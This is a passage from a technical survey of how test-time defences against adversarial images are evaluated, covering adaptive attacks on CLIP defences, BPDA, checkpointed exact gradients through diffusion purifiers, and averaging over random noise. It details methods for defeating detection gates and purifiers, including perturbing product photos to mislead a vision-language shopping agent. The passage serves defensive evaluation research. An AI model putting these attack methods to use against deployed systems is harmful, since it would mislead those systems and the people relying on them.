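| purifies the input with a single gradient step | APGD | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| adds noise and removes it with a generative model | APGD averaged over the noise (EOT) | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
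| lowers a detector's estimate that the input is adversarial | APGD with BPDA | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| passes features through a layer defined by a differential equation | APGD computed on the static model | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| restores natural image structure using a contrastive loss | APGD with BPDA and EOT | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| perturbs the input to raise the loss for all classes at once | APGD with BPDA and EOT, computed on a shortened version of the defence | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
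| raises the classifier's confidence in its own prediction | RayS | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

The 34.5% for the activation-correcting defence is Croce and colleagues' own reproduction of the original test. Its developers had claimed 50%.

Croce and colleagues conclude that none of the nine defences significantly improves on static models in general, though some did improve on the particular model underneath them. The noise-removing defence raised a model with no robustness to 33.7%. But every adversarially trained model in the table does better than that without a test-time defence, and the noise-removing defence takes 176 times as long per prediction as its static model. Where the static model was already robust, four of the five defences lowered its accuracy and one left it unchanged. Three of those four drops are only one or two points on about 1,000 images, so it may be safer to say that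 these defences added nothing than that they did harm.

The activation-correcting defence shows how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the attacker knowing the defence. Its developers had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to drive the corrections to zero and compute gradients through the whole optimisation. Croce and colleagues attacked it without doing either. They let the defence compute its corrections, then took the gradient through the final prediction with those corrections in place. With the same 20 steps of PGD as in the oblivious test, accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5%, so knowing the defence accounted for 25 points of the drop. Switching to APGD, a better optimiser, lowered accuracy by about four more points, to 5.6%.

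Attackers needed less knowledge to break the confidence-raising defence. It raises the classifier's confidence in the label already chosen without changing that label, so the defended model makes almost exactly the same mistakes as the static model. Those mistakes are harder to find, though, because the loss becomes nearly flat. RayS, which uses neither the loss nor confidence scores, reduced both the defended and undefended models to 66.6% accuracy. APGD images computed on the static model reduced both to 63.7%.

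An attack from the static model can also fail because AutoAttack, by default, returns the unmodified image whenever it finds no adversarial example or the model was already wrong. If the static model is fairly robust, most of the "attacked" images that the evaluator passes to the defence are therefore clean. Against the differential-equation defence, images from AutoAttack left accuracy at 60.9%. APGD images from the same static model, including those that had failed to fool it, lowered accuracy to 52.2%. The evaluator has to keep the failed perturbations because some of them will work on the defended system.

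### The assumption behind many CLIP defences

Most test-time defences for CLIP are newer than that study, but some have since had similar results. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) examines six recent defences claimed to be state of the art. It finds that their robustness is substantially overestimated and that they fail under basic adaptive attacks.

According to the paper, the six defences share a weakness. Each measures a property of the incoming image, assumes that this measurement differs between clean and attacked images, and uses it to decide whether to keep or alter CLIP's prediction. The paper's attack, CLIP-MAD (for "Manipulating Assumed Difference"), produces attacked images for which the assumption is false. It avoids compute-intensive full gradient calculations and can be combined with existing attacks. In experiments on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the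 robustness of a range of defences.

Several defences described earlier depend on a measurement of this kind:

| Defence | Measurement | Treats the image as attacked if |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | how far weak random noise moves the embedding | it moves unusually little |
| the gate in *Beyond False Stability* | how far strong random noise moves the embedding | it moves unusually far |
| ATAC | whether flipping and rotating the image shift the embedding in a consistent direction | the shifts agree closely |

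The measurements separate clean images from ordinary PGD images, and newer ones separate them better. *Beyond False Stability* replaced TTC's weak-noise test with its own strong-noise test and raised TTC's clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on attacked images stayed at about 70%. *TTP* also begins by arguing that existing strategies cannot reliably tell clean from adversarial inputs.

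But a separation observed on PGD images holds only for the images that PGD happens to produce. Let m(x) be the measurement, and suppose the defence intervenes when m(x) exceeds a threshold γ. An attacker who knows this can look for a perturbation that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and m(x + δ) ≤ γ

where f is the static model. If the attacker finds a δ that fools f under these constraints, the gate lets the image through and the defended system makes the same mistake as undefended CLIP. The attacker can also go the other way, by triggering the intervention on purpose and choosing a perturbation that the intervention makes worse or fails to fix.

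Testing more standard attacks does not show how well a defence withstands an attacker who knows it. *Beyond False Stability* tested its gate against four standard attacks, and the average of clean and attacked accuracy was never more than 2.6 points lower than under PGD. However, none of the four is designed to keep the drift below the threshold.

### Luring and avoiding a correction

Unlike most of the CLIP papers, *ATAC* reports both types of attack, on its own defence and on TTC. ATAC makes five altered copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated, and computes the shift from the original image's embedding to each copy's. If the shifts point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.85, it moves the original embedding a long way along their average.

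According to *ATAC*, this works so well against ordinary PGD because an untargeted attack pushes the image away from its true class, and the altered copies reveal the direction back. This resembles the explanation of label leakage. Stopping PGD as soon as CLIP's prediction was wrong made the push smaller and lowered ATAC's average accuracy on six datasets from 81.4% to 54.1%. An attacker could do that without knowing the details of ATAC.

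The two adaptive attacks have access to every part of the defence. "Avoid" is designed to fool CLIP while keeping the five shifts inconsistent, so that ATAC makes no correction. "Lure" is designed to make the shifts agree, so that ATAC does make a correction, and to maximise the loss of the whole pipeline, including that correction. For TTC, *ATAC* applies the name "Lure" to an attack that Xing and colleagues had proposed themselves, which is designed to limit how far the counterattack moves the embedding. "Avoid" increases both the classification loss and that distance. All the attacks use a budget of 4/255.

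| Attack | ATAC | TTC |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious PGD | 79.7% | 16.5% |
| Avoid | 24.6% | 2.4% |
| Lure | 7.7% | 1.1% |

These are averages of the paper's results for six datasets, recalculated because most of its printed averages do not match the rows above them. ATAC's lead over TTC shrinks from 63 points to less than seven.

Avoiding the correction was harder than exploiting it, at least with these attacks. *ATAC* suggests that raising the loss in an untargeted way tends to make the shifts agree, so the two goals of Avoid conflict. That seems plausible, and it means evaluators should not assume that evading a gate is always the best strategy.

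*ATAC* describes the remaining 7.7% accuracy as nontrivial robustness and counts the attacks' running time as a further advantage for the defence, since they take about 0.65 seconds per image, compared with 0.15 or less for TTC. Neither point is very reassuring. At that speed, an attacker could process 10,000 images in under two hours. The defence's own developers also wrote the attacks that produced the 7.7% figure, and trying both Lure and Avoid on every image might lower it further.

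### Attackers with partial knowledge

A defence's results can fall gradually or all at once as the attacker goes from knowing nothing about it to being able to optimise through all of it.

Malik and colleagues tested random noise as a defence for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and uses CLIP to process them. Without a defence, a strong ensemble attack at 8/255 reduced its average accuracy on visual questions from 54.6% to zero. Adding noise to each image raised performance to about that of models built on adversarially trained image encoders. The noise still helped substantially against an attacker who knew that the system added it and averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the image (EOT), with a noise range that covered the one in use.

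However, Malik and colleagues say that the benefit does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers without that access. The defence is so simple that an attacker who knows the type and range of the noise knows most of how it works. The difference between the two outcomes may therefore depend as much on how well each attack was optimised as on what the attacker knew.

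Lin and colleagues tested defences for an AI agent that shops on web pages. The agent, built on the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, chooses one of five products. The attacker tries to make it pick a wrong product by altering that product's photo, within a perturbation budget of 64/255, which is large enough to be visible. Attackers unaware of the defence used only the open model. Adaptive attackers started from the best of those perturbations and ran 60 more attack steps through the defence.

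| Defence | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier, one noise level for the whole page | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Diffusion purifier, more noise on regions the model attends to (DC-4) | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with stronger noise elsewhere | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The low-compute transformations lost most of their robustness once the attacker knew about them. Among the purifiers, the two versions of DC-4 are within two points of each other against an unaware attacker but 23 points apart against an adaptive one. With only 60 pages, each figure has a margin of error of up to 13 points, but a 23-point gap is unlikely to be chance. Part of the gap may reflect the attack, which averaged over only two noise draws per step. Stronger noise makes the purifier more thorough,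 but it also makes gradients harder to estimate. Lin and colleagues present the purifiers' adaptive results as upper bounds.

An attacker may not need to know the defence's exact setting. In a separate experiment, the model answered questions about text in photographs, at a budget of 8/255. One of the attacks produced perturbations designed to survive JPEG compression at qualities from 60 to 95, and a defence that compressed images much harder, at quality 20, kept 66.9% accuracy. Lin and colleagues then added a perturbation designed to survive qualities from 10 to 95, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. The attacker had guessed that the compression might be heavy but did not know the quality setting.

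### The case for keeping the defence hidden

Some researchers defend oblivious testing as more realistic. *Beyond False Stability* argues that real attackers rely on publicly available models and do not know which defence a deployed system uses. This argument has some merit, because anyone can download CLIP's weights, while the company that runs the system can keep its preprocessing secret. An attacker who posts an image online may also be unable to query the systems that will later process it. For such an attacker, the oblivious result is a fair estimate of the damage.

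The usual reply is that secrecy is an assumption separate from anything the defence does, and that a paper relying on it should say so. Cryptographers have likewise long assumed that an opponent knows the algorithm. They keep only a key secret, because a key is easier to replace after a leak than an algorithm. Most test-time defences have no key. Their developers publish the method and often the code, so the only secret is which published method a particular system uses. Lin and colleagues' compression experiment suggests that an attacker can cover several possibilities at once.

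*Beyond False Stability* also justifies its protocol on the grounds that its gate uses noise only to detect attacks and does not modify the image. This is a weak justification, because an adaptive attacker would try to manipulate the detection signal.

The secrecy assumption can also be put into numbers. If a share p of attackers know the defence, the expected accuracy is

(1 − p) · M(oblivious) + p · M(adaptive)

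With *ATAC*'s averages of 79.7% and 7.7%, the result is 61.7% if a quarter of attackers know the defence and 43.7% if half do. Nobody knows p for a real system, and it probably rises as a defence becomes popular. Reporting both accuracies lets readers apply their own estimate of p, whereas reporting only the accuracy against oblivious attackers amounts to setting p to zero.

Papers can also report very different results under the same oblivious attack, even though sharing an attack is supposed to make them comparable. *Beyond False Stability* and Jang and colleagues both tested TTC on the same eight datasets, using 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 against an undefended CLIP model of the same size. TTC's average robust accuracy was 69.7% in one paper and 4.3% in the other. The two CLIP models had different training data, and the papers may have configured TTC differently.

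### Who moves last

Another objection to the fully informed attacker concerns the order of moves. The developer of a static model must commit to it before the attack, but a test-time defence acts after the attacked image arrives, so perhaps an evaluation should credit it with the last move. Xing and colleagues' term "counterattack" suggests this view. In their account, the end user runs the counterattack at test time and, unlike the attacker, doesn't need to keep the change imperceptible.

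The difference can be written with two orders of optimisation. Let θ stand for everything the defender can adjust. If the attacker moves last, the loss is

min over θ of max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

If the defender moves last, it is

max over δ of min over θ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

This defender-last order is the maximin threat model. A defender who could choose the best θ for each attacked image would never have a higher loss than one who had to commit to θ before the attack, as in the attacker-last order.

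Actual defences fall short of that ideal, because finding the best θ requires the true label y, which is what the system is supposed to predict. What they have is a fixed procedure A that computes the adjustments from the incoming image, so that θ = A(x + δ). Substituting this gives

max over δ of L(f_A(x+δ)(x + δ), y)

which is an ordinary attack on one fixed function. An attacker who has a copy of A can run it on every candidate perturbation before sending anything, and the advantage of moving last disappears.

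Suppose a defender has two models, A1 and A2, and each fails on perturbations the other can handle. The defender runs a test on each image to decide which model to use. This may work every time against an attacker who does not know about the test, but one who does will look for a perturbation that fools A1 and also makes the test select A1. If the defender flips a coin instead, the attacker cannot predict which model will run, and a perturbation that fools only one of them will fail half the time.

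Moving last therefore helps the defender only if the defence uses something the attacker cannot reproduce. Random draws might qualify, as might data that arrives after the attack, such as other people's images in the same batch. The maximin model is easiest to justify for defences that adapt to many test inputs together, because the attacker may control only one of those inputs.

Croce and colleagues considered attackers who could influence one image in a batch or the whole batch, and who might know a defence's external images or have to guess what they were like. One of the nine defences they evaluated, based on a contrastive loss, used both randomness and other images from the batch. It scored 58.4% under their attack, and 56.4% when they fixed the random seed. Randomness therefore added about two percentage points, but the defence still scored below its static model's 59.4%.

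An evaluator who uses the maximin model should name the information the defender receives after the attacker has committed. The evaluator can then test how much that information matters by giving the attacker a substitute, such as a batch of similar images, and measuring how far accuracy falls.

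## Getting gradients through the defence

An attacker with full access to a defended system still has to work out how to change the pixels. For a static model, backpropagation computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change. A test-time defence can block that calculation, distort it or make it too large for the available memory. Evaluators then use approximate gradients, and much of the robustness reported for purification defences comes from attacks that used poor approximations.

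### What the static model's gradient leaves out

Suppose the defence is a purifier g and the classifier behind it is f, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient the attacker needs is

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_zL(f(z), y), at z = g(x)

Here z is the purified image, and J_g(x) is the Jacobian of g, the matrix of derivatives of each pixel of z with respect to each pixel of the input.

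An attacker who ignores the defence computes ∇ₓL(f(x), y), which is wrong in two ways. The gradient is evaluated at x, although the classifier receives the purified image g(x). It also omits the defence's Jacobian, J_g, and so doesn't reflect which changes survive purification.

A hypothetical two-pixel image shows how the static gradient can fail. The purifier replaces both pixels with their average. The classifier's loss rises by 3 for each unit of the first pixel and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, so the static gradient is (3, −1). A sign step of size ε raises the first pixel by ε and lowers the second by ε. This increases the undefended classifier's loss by 4ε but leaves the defended system's loss unchanged, because the average stays the same. Multiplying the static gradient by the purifier's Jacobian gives the true gradient, (1, 1). A sign step of the same size along this gradient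 raises both pixels by ε and increases the defended system's loss by 2ε.

Ignoring g gives the exact gradient only where the defence leaves the image unchanged, for instance when a detection gate lets it through. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass of the classifier, so this option needs by far the least compute.

### BPDA: a stand-in for the backward pass

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for defences that have no useful gradient. JPEG compression is an example. It rounds numbers, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Many such defences return an image close to the one they receive, and for these the simplest version of BPDA replaces J_g with the identity matrix:

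∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_zL(f(z), y), at z = g(x)

The attacker runs the real defence forwards, takes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies it to the original pixels as if the purifier passed every change through intact. The gradient is therefore taken at the right image, but the purifier's Jacobian is still a guess. In the general form of BPDA, the attacker picks any differentiable function that resembles the layer that obstructs the gradient, and uses it only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on the forward pass as well made the attack many times less effective or made it fail completely. BPDA also tends to need more attack steps, because each step is slightly wrong.

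"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. Attacks using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) and related techniques broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

The identity is exactly right for a defence that only adds random noise, because the noise does not depend on the image. It can be badly wrong for a purifier, even one whose output looks almost the same as its input. A good purifier returns nearly the same picture with or without a small perturbation, so an attacker's changes hardly affect its output, whereas under the identity they would pass through in full. In the two-pixel example, BPDA with the identity gives (3, −1) again, and the attack still has no effect.

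In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) compared BPDA with differentiating through the defence itself, for several purifiers on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Where the full defence would not fit in memory, they differentiated through a shortened version.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, gradient through the defence |
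|---|---|---|
| DISCO, which predicts clean pixel colours | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| ADP, which denoises with a learned score function | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP, a diffusion purifier, without guidance | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| GDMP, guided by squared pixel error | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| GDMP, guided by structural similarity | 74.0% | 6.9% |

GDMP guides the denoising so that the result stays close to the incoming image. Its three variants look equally robust under BPDA. The variant guided by structural similarity has the highest clean accuracy, 93.8%, so a developer who tested only with BPDA would probably have chosen it, even though it is by far the easiest of the three to break. Staying close to the incoming image presumably also preserves some of the attacker's perturbation.

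BPDA can also weaken an attack on a defence that is already differentiable. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) propose a set of small learned filters that sit in front of an ImageNet classifier and change the image only slightly. They attacked this defence with gradients through the filters and again with BPDA, averaging over the random choice of filter both times. BPDA was the weaker attack in all eight comparisons, by 1.5 to 9 points. For one classifier, they highlight in the text the 60.2% accuracy under PGD with BPDA, but the 53.8% from the direct gradient is a tighter bound on robustness.

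### Why long purifiers exhaust memory

If g is differentiable, the obvious remedy is to backpropagate through it. Backpropagation needs the intermediate values of every layer from the forward pass, and ordinary software keeps them all in memory. In its usual CIFAR-10 setting, DiffPure removes noise in 100 steps, each a full pass through a deep network, so the memory required grows in proportion to the number of steps. Kang, Song and Li (2023) found in *DiffAttack* that, for a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory before it reached 30 steps.

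Nie and colleagues avoided the problem with the adjoint method, which treats purification as a continuous process governed by a differential equation and obtains the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. The intermediate images don't need to be stored, and in theory the gradient is exact. In practice the solver has to reconstruct those images, and the gradient's quality depends on how accurately it does so. The method also does not apply to purifiers defined as a fixed sequence of discrete steps.

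Lee and Kim tested the adjoint method on a defence that passes features through a layer defined by a differential equation and is small enough for ordinary backpropagation. The underlying classifier had a robust accuracy of 53.7%. The defence appeared to raise this to 57.8% when the attack used adjoint gradients. With direct backpropagation, accuracy fell to 49.3%, so the defence actually lowered robust accuracy by about four points.

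Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps on a graphics card with 40 GB of memory, so for longer purifiers they use their own substitute, a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. The attacker therefore builds a copy of the defence with fewer steps, say five, backpropagates through the copy, and tries the resulting perturbations on the real defence.

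The surrogate's gradient is exact only if the surrogate has the same steps as the defence. Otherwise its quality depends on how well a few large steps approximate many small ones. The match does not have to be perfect. When Lee and Kim attacked a purifier with gradients from a different sampling rule, robust accuracy was only about two to three points higher than with the matching rule. The surrogate is also fast, so it makes sense to try it before slower attacks. It would be a poor choice for a defence whose steps do very different things, because a shortened copy might leave out something important.

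### Recomputing instead of storing

An attacker can compute the exact gradient through a purifier in limited memory by discarding intermediate values and recomputing them when needed. This is gradient checkpointing, an older technique for training large networks.

1. Run the purifier forwards without keeping the layers' intermediate values. Save only the image after each step and the random noise used in that step.
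2. Classify the purified image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to it.
3. Load the saved image and noise for the last denoising step, and run that single step again, this time keeping its intermediate values.
4. Backpropagate through the step to get the gradient with respect to the image that entered it, then free the memory.
5. Repeat for the step before, until the gradient reaches the original input.

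If D is one denoising step and zₜ its noise, each round computes

∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂D(xₜ, zₜ)/∂xₜ

This is the ordinary chain rule, so the result is exact for the noise the attacker drew. The attacker must save that noise, because rerunning the step with fresh noise would differentiate a different function. The saved images take up little space. For CIFAR-10, 100 images with their noise need about 2.5 MB at standard precision.

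Kang and colleagues applied the idea to diffusion purification under the name segment-wise backpropagation, and their memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps. *DiffAttack* combines it with a change to the attack's objective, which addresses a separate problem. An exact gradient through thousands of layers may still be useless if it shrinks towards zero or blows up on the way. *DiffAttack* therefore adds a second term to the classification loss:

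L = L_class + λ · L_dev

L_dev measures how far the image at each denoising stage lies from the noisy image at the same stage of the forward process. Raising it pushes the reconstruction away from those images throughout purification, which gives the attacker a gradient signal that has not passed through the whole chain. If the weight λ is too large, the attack disrupts the reconstruction at the expense of changing the label. Applying the term at stages spread evenly over the process worked better than concentrating it at the beginning or the end.

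*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also computes the exact gradient by checkpointing. It uses this gradient with PGD instead of AutoAttack, and questions whether AutoAttack is reliable for randomised purifiers.

### MEFA's measurements

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, May 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of the resources needed to compute exact gradients. The framework combines checkpointing with PGD, averages each gradient over 20 noise draws, and scores the finished images by purifying each one repeatedly. Its recomputed gradients matched those from ordinary backpropagation to about one part in a million.

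The memory test used an attack on one CIFAR-10 image, run on a 16 GB graphics card. With ordinary backpropagation, memory use rose linearly with the number of purification steps and exceeded the card's capacity after 150. With MEFA, memory use stayed constant up to 1,500 steps, but the attack took roughly twice as long, as expected, because every step runs forwards twice.

Attacking DiffPure took 18 minutes per image with MEFA, 23 with the adjoint method and four with the surrogate. On the same 510 images, robust accuracy was 41.8% under MEFA and 50.6% under the surrogate. Clean accuracy was 93.3% in the MEFA run and 87.1% in the surrogate run, so MEFA lowered accuracy by 51.5 points and the surrogate by 36.5. A complete MEFA experiment on DiffPure took nine days, though on workstation GPUs with only 12 GB of memory.

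Du and colleagues also ran BPDA with the same images, L-infinity budget (8/255) and scoring, which isolates the effect of the gradient.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | BPDA | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (continuous diffusion) | 93% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Purifier with discrete diffusion steps | 91% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based purifier, smooth version | 85% | 49.8% | 6.1% |

For the original energy-based purifier, the exact gradient is no better than BPDA. The purifier contains a network U that assigns low values to realistic images, and it moves the incoming image downhill on U in 1,500 small noisy steps. Each step is x − (η²/2)∇U(x) + ηz, where η is the step size and z is noise, and its Jacobian is I − (η²/2)∇²U(x). The original network used a piecewise-linear activation function, so the second derivative ∇²U is zero almost everywhere. The Jacobian of every step is then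 the identity, and so is their product. The exact gradient is correct at the point where the attacker computes it, but it gives no information about how purification changes the image's path a little further away.

Du and colleagues got round this by training a new purifier with the same structure but a smooth activation function. The 6.1% is for this smooth version. They also compare it with the 54.9% that the original's developers reported, but that figure is for a different network, so the fair comparison is the one in the table. The smooth version's result casts doubt on the original's robustness but doesn't disprove it. An evaluator could attack the original directly by using it for the forward pass and the smooth network for the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues point out that this method, BPDA, works even on a network that is already differentiable, if the substitute has more useful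 gradients.

Du and colleagues dispute that *DiffAttack* is also an exact-gradient attack, arguing that its code uses the adjoint method for continuous purifiers and approximates the chain rule for discrete ones. However, the algorithm Kang and colleagues describe for discrete steps uses the same chain rule as MEFA, and adding a term to the loss changes the objective without making its gradient inexact. The objection therefore seems stronger against the implementation than the method. It is a good reason to check any gradient code against ordinary backpropagation on a version of the defence short enough to allow it.

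### DiffPure from 71% to 46%

Researchers have re-evaluated DiffPure more often than any other purifier, so it shows how much reported robustness can change while the defence stays the same. The published figures cover two sizes of the same classifier, WideResNet-28-10 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. Researchers don't always quote figures for the same size, which makes some drops in robustness look bigger or smaller than they were.

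The figure of about 46% comes from *ADBM*, a paper on a rival purifier. In it, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure with the full gradient, computed by checkpointing, over 200 PGD steps with 20 noise draws per step. They compare their result with the earlier figures for the larger classifier, so it appears in that column below. All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Gradient used | Attack | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
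|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint (original evaluation, 2022) | AutoAttack | 70.6% | 71.3% |
| Surrogate with fewer denoising steps (2023) | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| Segment-wise, with *DiffAttack*'s extra loss (2023) | *DiffAttack* | 46.9% | 45.3% |
| Full gradient by checkpointing (2024) | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | – | 45.8% |
| Full gradient, MEFA (2026) | PGD, 100 steps, 20 draws | 41.8% | – |

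Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint gradient with the surrogate's gradient and, at the same time, replaced AutoAttack with PGD. Their other experiments on the smaller classifier make it possible to separate the effects of the two changes.

| | AutoAttack | PGD, averaged over noise |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint gradient | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Surrogate gradient | 63.6% | 46.8% |

The top-left figure is from Nie and colleagues, and the rest are from Lee and Kim. Neither change alone accounts for the drop. Switching from AutoAttack to PGD made the attack slightly weaker with adjoint gradients but 17 points stronger with surrogate gradients. An evaluator who improves the gradient should therefore compare the attacks again, because a different one may now be stronger.

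Li and colleagues used the same number of PGD steps and noise draws as Lee and Kim, but replaced the surrogate's gradient with the full gradient. Robust accuracy on the larger classifier fell further, from 51.1% to 45.8%.

However, the full gradient was not enough by itself. Chen and colleagues used checkpointing in 2023 and measured 53.5%, higher than the surrogate's result. Li and colleagues attribute this to too few attack steps or too few noise draws. In their own attack, they measured 46.2% after doubling the steps to 400 and 45.6% after doubling the draws to 40, both within the variation between runs. This is good evidence that their attack had converged. A differently designed attack might still do better. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging gradients over all the noise draws can weaken an attack.

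MEFA's 41.8% is lower again, but with 510 images the margin of error is about four points either way, and its classifier and scoring differ from *ADBM*'s. It is safer to say that DiffPure's robust accuracy at this budget is at most in the mid-forties than to treat the last few points as a real improvement in the attack. Repeated scoring also changes the result for *DiffAttack*. Du and colleagues measured 61.6% when they applied it to that attack's images.

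Even with this uncertainty, the practical conclusion about DiffPure has reversed. In Lee and Kim's comparison, the best of the larger adversarially trained static models kept about 66% accuracy under AutoAttack. DiffPure appeared to beat them at 71.3% without any adversarial training, but at 45.8% it is about 20 points behind. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, also identify incorrect gradients as one of two flaws in the case for diffusion purification, along with the way evaluators score a randomised defence.

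This kind of evaluation takes a lot of computation. For one image, the attack by Li and colleagues runs DiffPure's denoising network 400,000 times (200 attack steps times 20 draws times 100 denoising steps). They consider the computation worthwhile because the alternative is false confidence. BPDA still needs most of those runs because it also sends every draw through the real purifier, but it avoids the backward pass and the recomputation.

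### When the full gradient is out of reach

Lee and Kim recommend backpropagating through the whole defence if memory allows and using the surrogate otherwise. They prefer both to the adjoint method. Some evaluators will still be unable to use the full gradient, and the robust accuracy they measure is then an upper bound that may be loose by an unknown amount.

Guesmi and Shafique report a limit of this kind. In their table of adaptive attacks on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, they mark DiffPure as "NA" under BPDA with averaging, because backpropagating through the diffusion sampler needed more memory than they had. This explanation is slightly puzzling, since BPDA with the identity does not backpropagate through the sampler. Still, disclosing the gap is better than leaving DiffPure out.

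The same table also lists DiffPure at 40.93% under AutoAttack with averaging, which matches to two decimals the figure that Nie and colleagues obtained with adjoint gradients in 2022. Du and colleagues later reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22% at the same budget, on 100 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 classifier. A reader who takes 40.93% as the result of a strong adaptive attack may therefore overestimate DiffPure's robustness by almost a factor of two. Here the error favours the rival defence, but a later paper that copies the figure might use it to favour its own.

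An evaluator who cannot compute the full gradient should state which gradient the attack used, how many of the defence's steps it covered and why it did not cover the rest. For example, the evaluator could write, "Robust accuracy is at most 51% on 512 images. The attack used gradients from a surrogate with 20 of the defence's 100 denoising steps, because computing the full gradient needed more than 40 GB of memory. The true value may be much lower." The evaluator should not rank this figure against one from a defence that was attacked with the full gradient, or count a blank table entry as a successful defence.

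Memory alone is now a weak reason for not computing the full gradient, because checkpointing removes most of the problem and roughly doubles the running time. Time is a more serious obstacle, but an evaluator can limit it by using the full gradient on a sample of images. At MEFA's speed of 18 minutes per image, 50 images take 15 hours on a single card. Running the faster attack on the same images shows how many perturbations it misses, which gives a rough idea of how loose the bound on the full test set is. If the defence still works with fewer denoising steps, the evaluator can also attack that shorter version with exact gradients. Li and colleagues report that with five steps this takes about as much compute as AutoAttack, but the result applies only to the shorter version.

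## Handling randomised defences in the attack and in the score

Even an exact gradient through a randomised defence is exact only for the noise the attacker drew. The deployed system draws its own noise, so the attack may waste many steps on a noisy gradient, and the score depends partly on luck. More draws help with both problems, but the evaluator has to choose how many to use for each gradient (K) and for scoring each finished image (H).

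### Averaging gradients over the noise

Expectation over transformation (EOT) raises the average loss over the defence's randomness instead of the loss for a single draw. If g(x; ξ) is the purified image when the defence draws noise ξ, the attacker averages the gradients from K independent draws:

∇ₓ E[L(f(g(x; ξ)), y)] ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓL(f(g(x; ξₖ)), y)

The estimate is correct on average for any K. If the gradient from one draw has a standard deviation of σ at some pixel, the average gradient over K draws has a standard deviation of σ/√K there, so halving the noise takes four times as many draws.

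PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so noise affects a step only when it flips that sign. Suppose the true gradient at a pixel is 1 and the noise is roughly normal with standard deviation σ = 5. A single draw then gives the right sign 58% of the time, while averaging 20 draws gives it 81% of the time and averaging 100 draws gives it 98% of the time.

Kassis and colleagues measured this noise for DiffPure on one CIFAR-10 image. For each K, they computed the gradient 20 times and recorded the spread of the estimates. The spread fell steeply at first and levelled off at around 64 draws. Earlier work commonly used 10 draws, which they call a practical baseline, but they recommend at least 64 where accuracy is critical. Their own attacks used up to 128 draws, run in parallel.

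The spread of the gradients for one image does not show how many more images a larger K would break. It is more direct to raise K until robust accuracy stops falling:

1. Run the attack with 10 draws per gradient on a fixed set of images.
2. Double K, leave the other attack settings alone, and score the new images in the same way.
3. Stop when a doubling changes robust accuracy by no more than a repeat run does.
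4. Double the number of attack steps as a further check, since an attack with too few steps can also appear to have converged.

Li and colleagues ran this kind of check when they tested DiffPure with 40 draws instead of 20. The right K depends on the defence. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with their own attack, cutting K from 10 to 5 raised accuracy by only 1.4 points for DiffPure but by 7.5 points for LM, which adjusts the image until a diffusion model assigns it a high likelihood.

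AutoAttack has a version for randomised models, called Rand, but evaluators should not assume from this that it is the stronger attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* notes that Nie and colleagues found cases where Rand was weaker than the standard version.

### When the average gradient misleads

EOT works best if one perturbation can fool most draws. If the gradient favours a brighter pixel in half the draws and a darker one in the other half, the average gradient is close to zero, and increasing K only makes the estimate of that average more precise. Wang and colleagues call this the gradient dilemma and argue that it is common in diffusion-based purification.

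The DiffHammer attack estimates how likely each random draw of the defence is to belong to the largest group that a single perturbation can fool, then gives the gradients from that group more weight. To save time, it backpropagates through only one representative draw per step. Against DiffPure at 8/255, it lowered average accuracy to 42.5%, compared with 52.7% for PGD with ordinary averaging.

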